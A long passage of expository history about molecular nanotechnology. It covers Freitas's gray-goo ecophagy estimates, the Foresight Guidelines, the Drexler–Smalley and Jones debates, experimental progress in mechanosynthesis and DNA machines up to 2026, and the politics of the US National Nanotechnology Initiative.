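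Brown and Duguid also examined self-replication, the feature said to unite the three technologies. They argued that nothing replicates alone, because it needs food, the right conditions and an absence of enemies, all of which people can change. Their example of a failed forecast came from Thomas Malthus, who expected population to double every 25 years while the food supply grew only by a fixed amount each time. Over 200 years, that would mean 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. Population actually grew about sixfold, and farming kept up. They added that exaggerated fears also do harm, since Malthus's reasoning had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

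Brown and Duguid's account of how society restrains technology works best for things that people buy. Shoppers can restrain a company by refusing its modified maize, and regulators can do so by withdrawing its licence, because the company needs customers and permission. Joy was worried about a person who needs neither customers nor permission. Such a person is more likely to be stopped by restraints that they mention more briefly, such as colleagues who notice what is happening in a laboratory and public health services that can trace an outbreak.

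### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Almost nobody in this dispute had calculated anything, but Robert Freitas did so in the same month as Joy's essay. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) asked how long gray goo would take to eat an ecosystem, a process he called "ecophagy."

He started with the fastest case. The simplest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. All living things weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, and nearly a quarter of that is carbon, enough for 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of replicators. To reach that mass, a single machine weighing 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms would have to multiply its mass about 7 × 10^32 times. If every new part went to work at once, this would take 100 seconds × ln(7 × 10^32), or about 7,600 seconds, just over two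 hours. Machines drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth, but starting from many places would remove that delay.

Heat slows this down enormously. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would waste about 100 megajoules. His main calculation then runs as follows:

1. At 100 megajoules a kilogram, processing 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter releases 5 × 10^23 joules.
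2. A planet 4 degrees Celsius warmer than normal radiates about 10^16 watts more into space.
3. Dividing the heat by that rate gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months.

Replicators that worked faster would make the Earth hotter still, and satellites would detect them sooner. If temperatures reached the boiling point of water, the heat would begin to destroy their food. Replicators that worked slowly enough to avoid detection by heat sensors would take many years, and would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter a year just to outpace regrowth.

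The 20-month estimate is probably too long. By Freitas's own estimate, burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the heat in his first step. Replicators that live on biomass cannot give off more energy than it contains, so they could finish in about four months with the same warming. They could work faster than either figure if they heated the Earth more, since 4 degrees is only about the warming that climate scientists would notice at once. By Freitas's figures, replicators that heated the Earth to the boiling point of water could complete their last doubling in about 12 days, or in about a day if they wasted a tenth as much heat. The calculation therefore does not rule out Drexler's picture of a world reduced to dust in days, but it shows that replicators could not work that fast without noticeably heating the Earth.

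The paper is less reassuring about detection. Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined allowed early warning, but in one the warning is very short. Tiny solar-powered machines that build themselves from carbon in the air could darken the whole sky about three and a half hours after dimming the sunlight by one percent, the smallest drop that instruments of the time could detect. He proposed dropping defensive robots from a million sites, each with an 88-kilogram load, to sweep the air with a net of extremely fine fibres. People would have to build and store those robots beforehand, using nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's. In late 2000, Joy also objected to shields of this kind, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

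Freitas nevertheless recommended some relinquishment. He wanted an immediate international halt to experiments with artificial machines that forage and copy themselves, but would have let simulations continue. He also wanted satellites to watch for unexplained heat. Very little would have been lost, because nobody could build such a machine and hardly anyone had a use for one.

### The Foresight Guidelines and the fixed factory

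Foresight had begun writing rules of this kind before Joy's essay. According to the Foresight Institute, the Foresight Guidelines came out of a workshop that Drexler, Merkle, Miller, Peterson and eight others held in Monterey, California, on 19–21 February 1999. The June 2000 draft forbade artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers were to build machines that depend on something nature does not supply, such as a special fuel or broadcast instructions. Jacobstein wrote in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* that the aim was to support the active development of molecular nanotechnology while minimising the risks.

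The obvious model for Foresight's rules on replicators was the 1975 Asilomar meeting on gene splicing. But the biologists at Asilomar had experiments waiting, so their rules affected their work immediately. No laboratory was close to building a replicator, so following Foresight's rules required no sacrifice and gave little evidence that anyone would follow them once a sacrifice was required.

Later versions of the guidelines were meant for practitioners to use immediately. Version 4, in October 2004, consisted of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could grade themselves. Version 6, which Jacobstein (2006) presented in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, also covered nanoscale products already on sale. The Foresight Institute released it on the morning of a presentation to a US Senate committee meeting on nanotechnology. By then, the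 guidelines had shifted some of their focus from runaway replicators to the ordinary regulation of new materials.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued for dropping free-moving replicators in "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports the paper's main point, that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. In a nanofactory, the molecular machines sit in fixed rows inside a box, which the Foresight Institute compares in size to a microwave oven. They take purified chemicals and instructions from outside and cannot move about or find raw materials, so they could not run out of control.

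The design guards very well against accidents because it omits the parts that could cause them. But a nanofactory could still make another nanofactory on command, and supporters expected this to take about an hour. At that rate, an owner with enough chemicals and power could turn one factory into 2^24, or nearly 17 million, in a day. The reasons for fearing an arms race therefore remained. A hostile owner could also order the factory to make a replicator of the older kind, if anyone had designed one.

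### What copies itself in each technology

Joy's first step is clearly true of genetics. Organisms already copy themselves, carry their own instructions and find their own food, so neither a broadcast signal nor a fixed factory can restrain them. The second step is less certain. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon, which suggests that making one takes practical skill as well as written knowledge. Better tools may reduce the skill needed, which makes biology the field where Joy's fear of small groups is easiest to defend.

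Self-replication turned out to be optional in nanotechnology. The remaining danger is that someone will use a very productive factory to make weapons. Governments have dealt with that problem before by controlling equipment and supplies, but they have never had to control equipment that can duplicate itself in an hour.

Robots fit the group least well. A robot that copied itself physically would need mines, chip factories and power stations, or people willing to trade with it. Joy called the move from one intelligent robot to a robot species "only a small step", but it would mean automating most of an economy. Software copies itself easily. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle note that the simplest self-copying programs need between 16 and 808 bits, far less than any estimate for a mind, and computer viruses copy themselves without any intelligence. The danger from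 AI comes from its abilities and goals, and copying increases that danger by letting one system act in many places.

Joy's claim about rare materials is also wrong for the most capable AI. Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of scarce chips, which governments can find more easily than a laboratory in a garage. Once a developer publishes a trained model, however, anyone with suitable computers can run it and nobody can recall it. A government could therefore limit AI training much as it limits uranium enrichment, but after publication it would face the problem that Joy described.

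## Whether assemblers could be built: the scientific dispute from 1990 to 2026

Joy's fears about nanotechnology and Drexler's hopes for it both depended on the assumption that general molecular construction was an engineering problem. On this view, known physics permits machines that build large objects by putting reactive molecules in place, and people only have to find a way to make them.

The assumption combines several claims. A machine must be able to bring two molecules together so that they bond in the intended way. Enough reactions must work this way to make a wide range of products, including the machine's own parts. The mechanism must run reliably despite thermal motion. It must also be possible to build the first machine with existing tools. Critics and defenders often talked past each other because they were addressing different claims.

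### The chemists' objections of 1990

Simson Garfinkel, the journalist who compared *Engines of Creation* to a manifesto, had studied chemistry at MIT. He showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists he respected, and many of them laughed. Garfinkel's *Critique of Nanotechnology* (1990), a debate with Drexler in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, raised several of the objections that became famous a decade later.

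The MIT chemist Robert Silby complained that Drexler treated molecules as rigid parts, when they vibrate and bend. Drexler answered that everything vibrates and bends and machines work anyway, though he agreed that heat vibrations are a crucial design problem at this scale. Garfinkel added that a robot arm could easily pick up a single atom but would need a lot of energy to let go of it. Proteins move larger fragments, but each can grip only one or two kinds.

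Drexler conceded that his language had sometimes suggested building atom by atom. But he had in mind an arm with a standard hand that could hold many specialised tools, each carrying a reactive fragment. A conveyor would bring the tools, and enzyme-like devices would load them with molecules from the surrounding liquid.

The most specific charge came from Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, who said that some parts of Drexler's sliding-rod computer contained structures that could not exist. They resembled a four-atom carbon ring that reacts with others of its kind at only 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that a ring fixed inside a machine never meets another ring, so it has nothing to react with. By his account, he telephoned Danheiser, who agreed. It was a good answer, since chemists call a molecule unstable partly because of what it will meet in a flask, and a machine that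 controlled every encounter could use molecules that would not last in a flask.

Garfinkel also asked how a small set of tools could make a wide variety of products. Drexler said that organic chemists, living cells and home workshops all do this. But those are analogies. A full answer would have listed reactions that together could build an assembler, and nobody had such a list.

### *Scientific American* and the "cargo cult", 1996

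The next prominent attack was *Waiting for Breakthroughs* (Stix, 1996), a *Scientific American* news story about a Foresight conference. It described "nanoists" who prophesied abundance and researchers who doubted them, and it compared the nanoists' work to what Richard Feynman had called cargo cult science. Feynman meant work that looks like science but lacks what makes science succeed. The phrase refers to Pacific islanders who built imitation airfields in the hope that cargo planes would return.

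Foresight published a rebuttal by Merkle on the web. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, the magazine demanded that Foresight stop quoting the story, and Foresight refused. The magazine printed a letter from Feynman's son Carl, who wrote that calling nanotechnology a cargo cult because its machines did not exist yet was as absurd as calling astronautics one before Sputnik.

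The quarrel was mostly about tone and did little to resolve the dispute over the chemistry. A year later, Foresight welcomed an article on the magazine's website that praised NASA simulations of carbon nanotube gears. A simulation can show that such a gear would turn if it existed, but not how to make it.

In a more useful letter from the Foresight Institute's collection, the materials engineer David Forrest ranked six ways of making small structures by how much control they give over the paths of atoms and molecules. From least control to most, they were printing patterns on chips, ordinary chemical synthesis, self-assembling films, ribosomes, scanning probes and assemblers. Forrest wrote that only assemblers did not yet exist.

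### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, was a much more formidable critic. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him to work in nanotechnology, and he had become a leading advocate of public funding for nanoscale science. He thought stories about runaway replicators put that funding at risk.

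In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley calculated that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would take about 19 million years to make one mole of material, which for carbon is 12 grams. If the assembler and its copies first spent a minute replicating, together they could make the mole in less than a millisecond. Drexler and his colleagues replied that he had proposed a million atoms a second, and that an assembler running at Smalley's speed would overheat and fall apart. At the slower speed, the copying would take about 17 hours, which is still fast enough to alarm most people.

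Smalley then gave two reasons why no such machine could exist:

- **Fat fingers.** In a chemical reaction, every atom in the neighbourhood affects the others. Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate arm to control each one. The arms also consist of atoms, so they could not all fit into a space about a nanometre across.
- **Sticky fingers.** Atoms would cling to the arm that carried them, so it often could not release them in the right place.

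Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and three more in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society.

Drexler replied to the first objection that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that the atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so an arm only has to bring the whole molecule to the right place at the right angle. Smalley answered that a larger building block has even more atoms to control, and that the reaction must follow a narrow path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace" of possible arrangements.

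The physicist Richard Jones was himself sceptical of Drexler's machines, but he pointed out on his blog, Soft Machines, that Smalley's argument would also rule out ordinary chemistry, where nobody guides the atoms (*Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*). He compared the energy of the possible arrangements to a landscape, with the starting molecules in one valley, the product in another, and a mountain pass between them. Molecules nearly always take the lowest pass because the surrounding mountains are much harder to climb. Holding one molecule still on a surface leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong.

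Drexler's reply therefore answers the fat-fingers objection, but the landscape also shows that an assembler could use only reactions whose wrong alternatives have a much higher pass. Nobody knew how many such reactions there were. If the right reaction and a wrong one are otherwise similar, the right one is more frequent by a factor of about e^(ΔE/kT), where ΔE is how much higher the wrong reaction's pass is, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electron-volts. A gap of 0.1 electron-volts gives roughly 50 right reactions for each wrong one, which is acceptable in a flask but far too error-prone for a machine with millions of steps. A gap of 0.5 electron-volts gives about 300 million right reactions for each wrong one.

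Drexler answered the "sticky fingers" objection by designing a tool that can release the atom it carries. In one example, the tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and pushes it into a strained part of the workpiece, where it bonds. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other. Stickiness therefore doesn't rule out every tool. But this solution was a calculation, and every other kind of transfer would need a solution of its own.

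### Enzymes and the need for water

In his open letter, Drexler had compared assemblers with enzymes and ribosomes, which do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do such chemistry, but asked where an assembler would get them and how it would detect a broken one. He argued that enzymes work only in water and so could never make silicon, steel, copper or most of the other materials that modern technology uses.

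Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a liquid, would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed near the reaction would reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent. Spare parts would take over from broken ones. He expected such a machine to perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

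Smalley complained that Drexler had "walked out of the room" where they could talk about real chemistry. He had a point, because an enzyme does more than hold two molecules in position. It also surrounds them with precisely placed groups of atoms and changes shape as they react. The fact that enzymes work in water doesn't show that a stiff arm in a vacuum could build diamond.

But Smalley was wrong about water. A commenter on Jones's blog, Soft Machines, pointed out that researchers had studied enzymes without water for two decades, and that enzymes sometimes work better that way. Manufacturers also grow silicon crystals and diamond films without water, though they don't place the atoms individually. In Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but none who would endorse his claim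 about water.

Smalley's best argument came in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, and he expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list". Drexler had said that if one reaction fails, the designer should choose different conditions or a different product. That is sensible advice for making a single product, but a very short list may not include every reaction an assembler needs to build another assembler. Only experiments could show how long the list is.

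Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with scanning probes, reached a similar judgement. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he called Smalley's objections to the physical chemistry flawed, but said he had never understood why people claimed that schemes developed for particular materials would extend to nearly every element.

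Both men also had reasons to want to be right. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children. Freitas and Merkle noted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that declaring assemblers impossible "conveniently eliminates" worry about the weapons they might make. Drexler told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament, which would be true only if molecular manufacturing were possible.

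### Jones and the case for soft machines

Jones thought that Drexler's machines were consistent with the laws of physics but were the least promising way to build anything complicated at that scale. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he explained how conditions change as machines shrink. Surrounding molecules constantly jostle small parts, causing Brownian motion, and the parts flex. Surfaces attract each other so strongly that moving parts tend to stick. In a liquid, viscosity matters far more than momentum, so a tiny submarine could not coast.

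Cells use these conditions. A protein folds because random motion moves it through many shapes and the attraction between its parts holds the right one together. It can then do work by changing shape. Drexler's designs use stiff materials to suppress random motion, an approach Jones described as working against the grain of the nanoworld. He recommended soft materials and designs borrowed from biology.

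In *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, Drexler objected that Jones had illustrated the article with an artist's fantasy of a submarine and had ignored the chapters of *Nanosystems* on heat, friction and surface forces. Jones replied that nobody who had read the book could think Drexler was unaware of these problems. They agreed that copying biology was the best way to begin. Drexler expected later machines to be as different from cells as a jet aircraft is from a bird, while Jones thought that experiments would settle the question.

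Stiffness matters because heat moves the tip of an arm by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where s is the arm's stiffness and kT is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A tip with a stiffness of 25 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.013 nanometres, less than a tenth of the length of a carbon bond. A soft tip of 0.1 newtons per metre wobbles by 0.2 nanometres, more than the whole bond, so it could not be aimed at one atom rather than its neighbour. A stiff arm can therefore aim well enough in principle. Jones accepted this but doubted that a stiff arm was sufficient, because its supports and every other part would wobble too.

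In December 2006 he turned his doubts into research questions in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. Besides the wobble, he listed these problems:

- Small pieces of diamond may not keep their shape. Some rearrange so that a layer like graphite covers the surface.
- Simulations of sliding diamond surfaces gave much more friction than the estimates in *Nanosystems*, and the extra heat would make the parts less stable.
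- The proposed electric motor existed only in outline.
- The machinery needs an extremely clean vacuum but has to take in raw materials from outside.
- Nobody had a convincing plan for getting from existing tools to the first such machine.

Keeping unwanted molecules out of the factory's vacuum is harder than it may seem. A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10^25 atoms. Suppose they arrive one by one, mixed with an equal number of unwanted molecules, and pass through five filters in a row. If each filter lets through one unwanted molecule in a thousand, and the filters fail independently, 5 × 10^10 unwanted molecules still get in. A factory with 5 × 10^15 working devices could probably keep running for a while, since only one device in 100,000 would meet an unwanted molecule for each kilogram of product. But these filters are hypothetical, and Jones pointed out that the real pumps in cell membranes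 are flexible and do not need to be nearly so selective.

Jones told readers to think of the list as a referee's report on a $50 million proposal, which he would reject while offering $2 million for preliminary studies. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied to a later article by Jones, calling several of his points "research challenges, not showstoppers". Their group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, had kept a long list of unsolved problems since 2001 and added to it the points Jones and Moriarty raised. The two sides thus largely agreed about what was missing. In Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones reported some later progress on the first three challenges, though it seemed to have stopped around 2008, and he knew of no progress on the motor or the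 vacuum.

### The National Research Council review of 2006

The US National Research Council examined the question in a study ordered by Congress. The law required a study only of "molecular self-assembly", which, as The New Atlantis pointed out, chemists had already achieved, but the committee still spent four pages on Drexler's proposals. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the eventual speed, error rates, efficiency and range of reactions of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

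Supporters could take some comfort that the committee had identified no error, but its conclusion challenged Drexler's whole method. He had designed with wide margins so that his results would be a reliable minimum. The committee thought calculations about untested parts could not yet provide even that. It sensibly recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to measurements, since the dispute had so few.

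Two years earlier, Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature. Its report covered the subject briefly and cited mainly the letters between Drexler and Smalley, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of one Harvard chemist. The report is a good record of what prominent scientists believed, but it adds little to the arguments.

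### What scanning probes have built

Researchers can move single atoms. A scanning tunnelling microscope brings a very sharp metal tip close to a surface and measures the current that leaks across the gap. The tip can also drag an atom or break a bond. An atomic force microscope measures the force on its tip instead of a current. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM used a tunnelling microscope to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. The table compares this pattern with two later ones.

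| Year | Pattern | Temperature | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 35 xenon atoms on nickel | 4 degrees above absolute zero | 22 hours, or 38 minutes an atom |
| 2008 | 12 atoms spelling "Si", made by swapping silicon and tin | Room temperature | 90 minutes, or 7.5 minutes an atom |
| 2016 | A memory of 8,128 bits, each stored by the position of a missing chlorine atom | 77 degrees above absolute zero | 10 minutes to rewrite 64 bits, or about 9 seconds a bit |

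The 2016 memory, built by Sander Otte's group at Delft University of Technology, held a passage from Feynman's 1959 talk. Seventeen of its 144 blocks were unusable. All three patterns are a single layer of atoms on a prepared surface, and none does mechanical work.

Mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts, is harder than moving atoms. Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues in Berlin came close in 2000. They used a microscope tip to remove iodine from two small molecules, push the remaining fragments together and join them into a biphenyl molecule. Jones thought this was just the kind of reaction that Smalley's argument would forbid. But the reaction took place at 20 degrees above absolute zero, and the tip had to inject electrons because pushing alone was not enough.

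Later experiments used force alone. In 2003 a group at Osaka University pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope against a silicon surface to pull out a chosen atom, then put an atom back in the gap. In 2017 Robert Wolkow's group at the University of Alberta bonded a single hydrogen atom, carried on the tip, to a chosen silicon atom. Researchers have therefore carried out a few simple steps of mechanosynthesis on silicon.

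Carbon has been much harder. In 2008 a British research council gave Moriarty about £1.7 million over five years to try reactions that Freitas and Merkle had calculated for building diamond. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth with a tip, but did not build diamond. This project is some of the best evidence on whether the field lacked only money, because a skilled, funded group tried the proposed reactions and found even the preparatory steps difficult.

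One recurring problem is that researchers cannot see the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip. In 2025 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies addressed this by reversing the usual setup. They fixed specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and lowered the tip onto them. The team used the molecules to determine the tip's shape and to repeatedly pull hydrogen atoms off it. Removing hydrogen is a useful first step because it leaves a reactive spot where another atom could attach. The team hoped to extend the method to other elements.

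These experiments are still extremely far from a nanofactory. Drexler's figures in *Nanosystems* are more than a million operations a second for each device and under 10,000 seconds to make a one-kilogram product. If each operation places one carbon atom, that takes about 5 × 10^15 devices working together. A single tip working at the pace of the 2016 memory, one atom every nine seconds, would take about a billion times the age of the universe to make the same product.

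Reliability matters as much as speed. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a structure that takes 100 steps comes out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one that takes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. An operator can inspect a flat pattern and correct mistakes, but cannot reach a mistake inside a solid block once the next layers cover it.

### Machines made of DNA and small molecules

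Chemists and biologists have made more progress with the soft approach that Jones recommended. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a chosen shape about 100 nanometres across. Billions of copies can form in a single test tube. The molecules reach their places by random motion, so no one has to position them.

Some of these structures move and carry things:

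- In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a molecular ring that slides along a thread, collects amino acids in order and joins them into a chain. It took 36 hours to add three, while a bacterial ribosome adds about 20 a second. About 10^18 of these machines ran at once, so together they made a visible amount.
- In 2017 Lulu Qian's group at the California Institute of Technology made a DNA robot that walks over a surface and sorts two kinds of cargo. It took about a day to sort six molecules, with a success rate of around 80 percent.
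- In 2018 a group in Munich used electric fields to swing a 25-nanometre DNA arm in thousandths of a second.
- In 2023 researchers at New York University and their colleagues reported a DNA robot about 100 nanometres across that folds to bring parts together and joins them. It can also copy itself.

The New York robot is a replicator, though a very limited one. Researchers must prepare its DNA parts beforehand and drive each cycle by changing the temperature and shining ultraviolet light. It could not survive outside the laboratory. It shows that a machine can copy itself without being able to make anything like the range of products Drexler expected from assemblers.

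DNA is much too soft to place single atoms. In 2015, Drexler described to Open Philanthropy a plan for getting around this, starting with a kind of printer that works in liquid. Motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover a reactive spot on the workpiece, and a building block drifting in the liquid would attach there. These printers would make better ones from stiffer materials. At an intermediate stage, machinery would control where a molecule went while random motion turned it to the right angle. Only the final stage would work without liquid.

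This plan does not require a floppy machine to do precise work with atoms, but it does not fully answer Jones's objection. He could see no way to get from machines that depend on water and random motion to machines that must exclude both. Drexler described a gradual series of steps, but he had not written much about the switch from wet to dry machines, and nobody has yet built the printer.

### The 2007 roadmap and the position in 2026

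The most organised attempt to plan these steps was the *Technology Roadmap for Productive Nanosystems*, which Foresight and the research organisation Battelle published in 2007. It covered scanning probes and self-assembling molecules such as DNA and proteins. Jones, who served on its working group, thought it gave a good list of what researchers needed to do but little detail about how to do it. No large programme followed to carry it out.

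In 2015 Drexler did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might build one in that time. He blamed the slow progress on misconceptions about whether the technology was possible and on a lack of coordinated work. Jones blamed the difficulty of the science, and estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand research on molecular machines. Moriarty's results support Jones on the probe route. Nobody has made an equally direct attempt at Drexler's soft route, so his explanation could still be right there.

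Drexler's ten years ended in January 2025 without a nanofactory. Foresight itself now gives much of its attention to soft machines. Its *Molecular Machines* (2021) covers light-driven molecules, DNA nanotechnology and assemblies of proteins. AI programs can design new proteins that might serve as parts.

As of December 2026, researchers can remove or place single atoms on a few well-prepared surfaces, slowly and usually in extreme cold. They can also make enormous numbers of self-assembling DNA structures, some of which carry out a short sequence of movements. The assembler is still the only one of the six methods Forrest ranked thirty years ago that does not exist. No machine builds a three-dimensional object from a stream of small molecules under general program control, and no machine made by mechanosynthesis has produced a part for another.

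## Government programmes and critics of the futurists' reasoning, 2000 to 2026

While Drexler and Smalley argued about assemblers, the US government was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research it called nanotechnology. Drexler's promises had helped create the enthusiasm behind that spending, but very little of the money went to molecular manufacturing. The futurists' habit of grouping several technologies together also entered official reports, in a changed form, and attracted a new kind of critic, mostly philosophers and historians who cared less about whether an assembler would work than about how people reasoned from the possibility of one.

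### How the National Nanotechnology Initiative began

In June 1992 Drexler told a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore that building things molecule by molecule could be cleaner and more efficient than any existing method. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) describes Drexler and his colleagues as the vanguard of a campaign that ended in government funding for more conventional research.

At first, molecular nanotechnology and ordinary nanoscale science were hard to tell apart. In *A Policy Framework for Developing a National Nanotechnology Program*, Smith (1998) put worldwide spending on "molecular nanotechnology" at more than $1 billion a year, a figure that makes sense only if it includes ordinary nanoscale science. Smith thanked Smalley, Merkle and Christine Peterson together as leaders of the field, but noted that Smalley and Merkle disagreed about whether anyone could build a controllable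 self-assembler.

Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, organised the official programme. According to McCray, he wanted to rid nanotechnology of exaggerated claims and present it as a realistic field of research. In March 1999 he asked the White House for about $500 million a year. That June Smalley, who had cancer, told a House committee about the medical breakthroughs the research might bring. On 21 January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) at Caltech, where Feynman had taught. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, neither of which requires an assembler.

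Lane and Kalil (2005), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, recall how they argued for the programme inside the White House. Congress provided $422 million for the first year, up from $270 million the year before, and annual funding passed $1 billion within five years. The campaign kept part of Drexler's picture. In 1998 Lane had told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces directly to Drexler's writings.

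The official definition of nanotechnology had three parts: work at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, structures with new properties because of their size, and the ability "to control or manipulate on the atomic scale". Drexler's proposed assembler would meet all three, but so would many new coatings and catalysts. The definition covered so many other projects that agencies could spend the whole budget without funding Drexler's.

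Researchers had good reason to use the word "nanotechnology". Munshi, Kurian and colleagues observe in *A Map of the Nanoworld* that scientists learn to describe their work in fashionable terms, and that people were crediting nanotechnology with ordinary improvements in cosmetics, plastics and computer chips. According to the Foresight Institute, a British trade journal was already using a similarly broad definition in 1987, so the broad meaning was not invented in 2000 to exclude Drexler.

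### Why molecular manufacturing received so little

In 2003 Congress wrote the programme into law. An early version of the bill ordered a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if the idea proved sound. The final version instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which led to the National Research Council's 2006 review. The New Atlantis reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, had admitted asking Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The alliance's president nevertheless mocked people who suspected a "devious cabal".

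Congress took up the futurists' worries more than their proposal. Kurzweil and Peterson both testified at a House hearing in April 2003. That December, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required officials to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a study of responsible development, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and defensive technologies, although Congress had dropped the study of whether anyone could build such machines.

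The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Those authorisations ended with the 2008 fiscal year, but many of the act's other provisions have no end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The act still contained the passages on AI and self-replication after its amendment in December 2022.

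Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed the exclusion on a coalition seeking funds. He argued that Feynman's vision had made the word "nanotechnology" famous, and that a broad definition then let specialists from unrelated fields share its prestige. In his account, these specialists misunderstood the vision and feared that public alarm about its dangers would threaten their grants, so their leaders tried to redefine nanotechnology to cover everything except the original idea. The Foresight Institute similarly attributed Smalley's attack in *Scientific American* to his fear that Joy's essay would damage government funding.

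Many scientists gave the simpler explanation that the machines were impossible or too remote to plan for. Munshi and colleagues report that a National Science Foundation workshop in September 2000 dismissed the idea that such radical nanotechnology might appear soon. According to McCray, other critics complained that enthusiasts were using up a reputation that laboratory scientists had earned.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A chemist who thinks assemblers are impossible has more reason to resent losing funding because the public fears them. The lobbying over the 2003 study supports Drexler, since people who were sure the idea would fail had little to lose from an official report confirming that. But McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay influenced the 2000 debate in Congress, and Smalley's chemical objections were sincere, even where they were wrong.

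The 2006 review recommended experiments, which gave the programme a chance to settle some of these questions. Some years later, The New Atlantis wrote that no federal research money had gone even to those experiments. The US Department of Energy eventually funded a few small projects on atomically precise manufacturing. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* expressed doubt that a lack of money was preventing experiments. Moriarty's funded but unsuccessful attempt to build diamond supports that doubt.

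Cost alone is a poor excuse for the neglect, however. Jones's estimate of $150 million over ten years comes to $15 million a year, or at most 1.5 percent of a programme that spent more than $1 billion a year. That would have been a reasonable price for better evidence. Drexler wanted much more. In an open letter to the president, he asked for molecular machine systems to be "a central priority" of the initiative. The scientific case for that was far weaker than the case for a few exploratory grants.

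### Four ways to group the technologies

Roco also helped give the futurists' grouping of technologies an official form. In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a workshop on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, or NBIC. Roco and William Bainbridge, a sociologist at the foundation, edited the report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002).

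Roco and Bainbridge argued that the four fields meet at the nanoscale because the basic parts of living and artificial systems are similar in size. A DNA molecule is about 2 nanometres wide, the gap between nerve cells at a synapse is about 20, and the smallest features on computer chips were approaching 100. Scientists can therefore study all of them with related instruments and, in time, connect them. A nanoscale sensor might read signals from a nerve cell and pass them to a computer, while cognitive scientists worked out what the signals meant. The contributors expected direct links between brains and machines, stronger and healthier bodies, and better cooperation between people, much of it within twenty years.

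The NBIC argument differs from Drexler's loop, in which each technology speeds up the other. It rests on a shared scale, which makes cooperation easier but does not by itself speed up progress. A shared scale also doesn't provide a shared theory, since someone can measure every synapse in a brain and still not know what the person is thinking.

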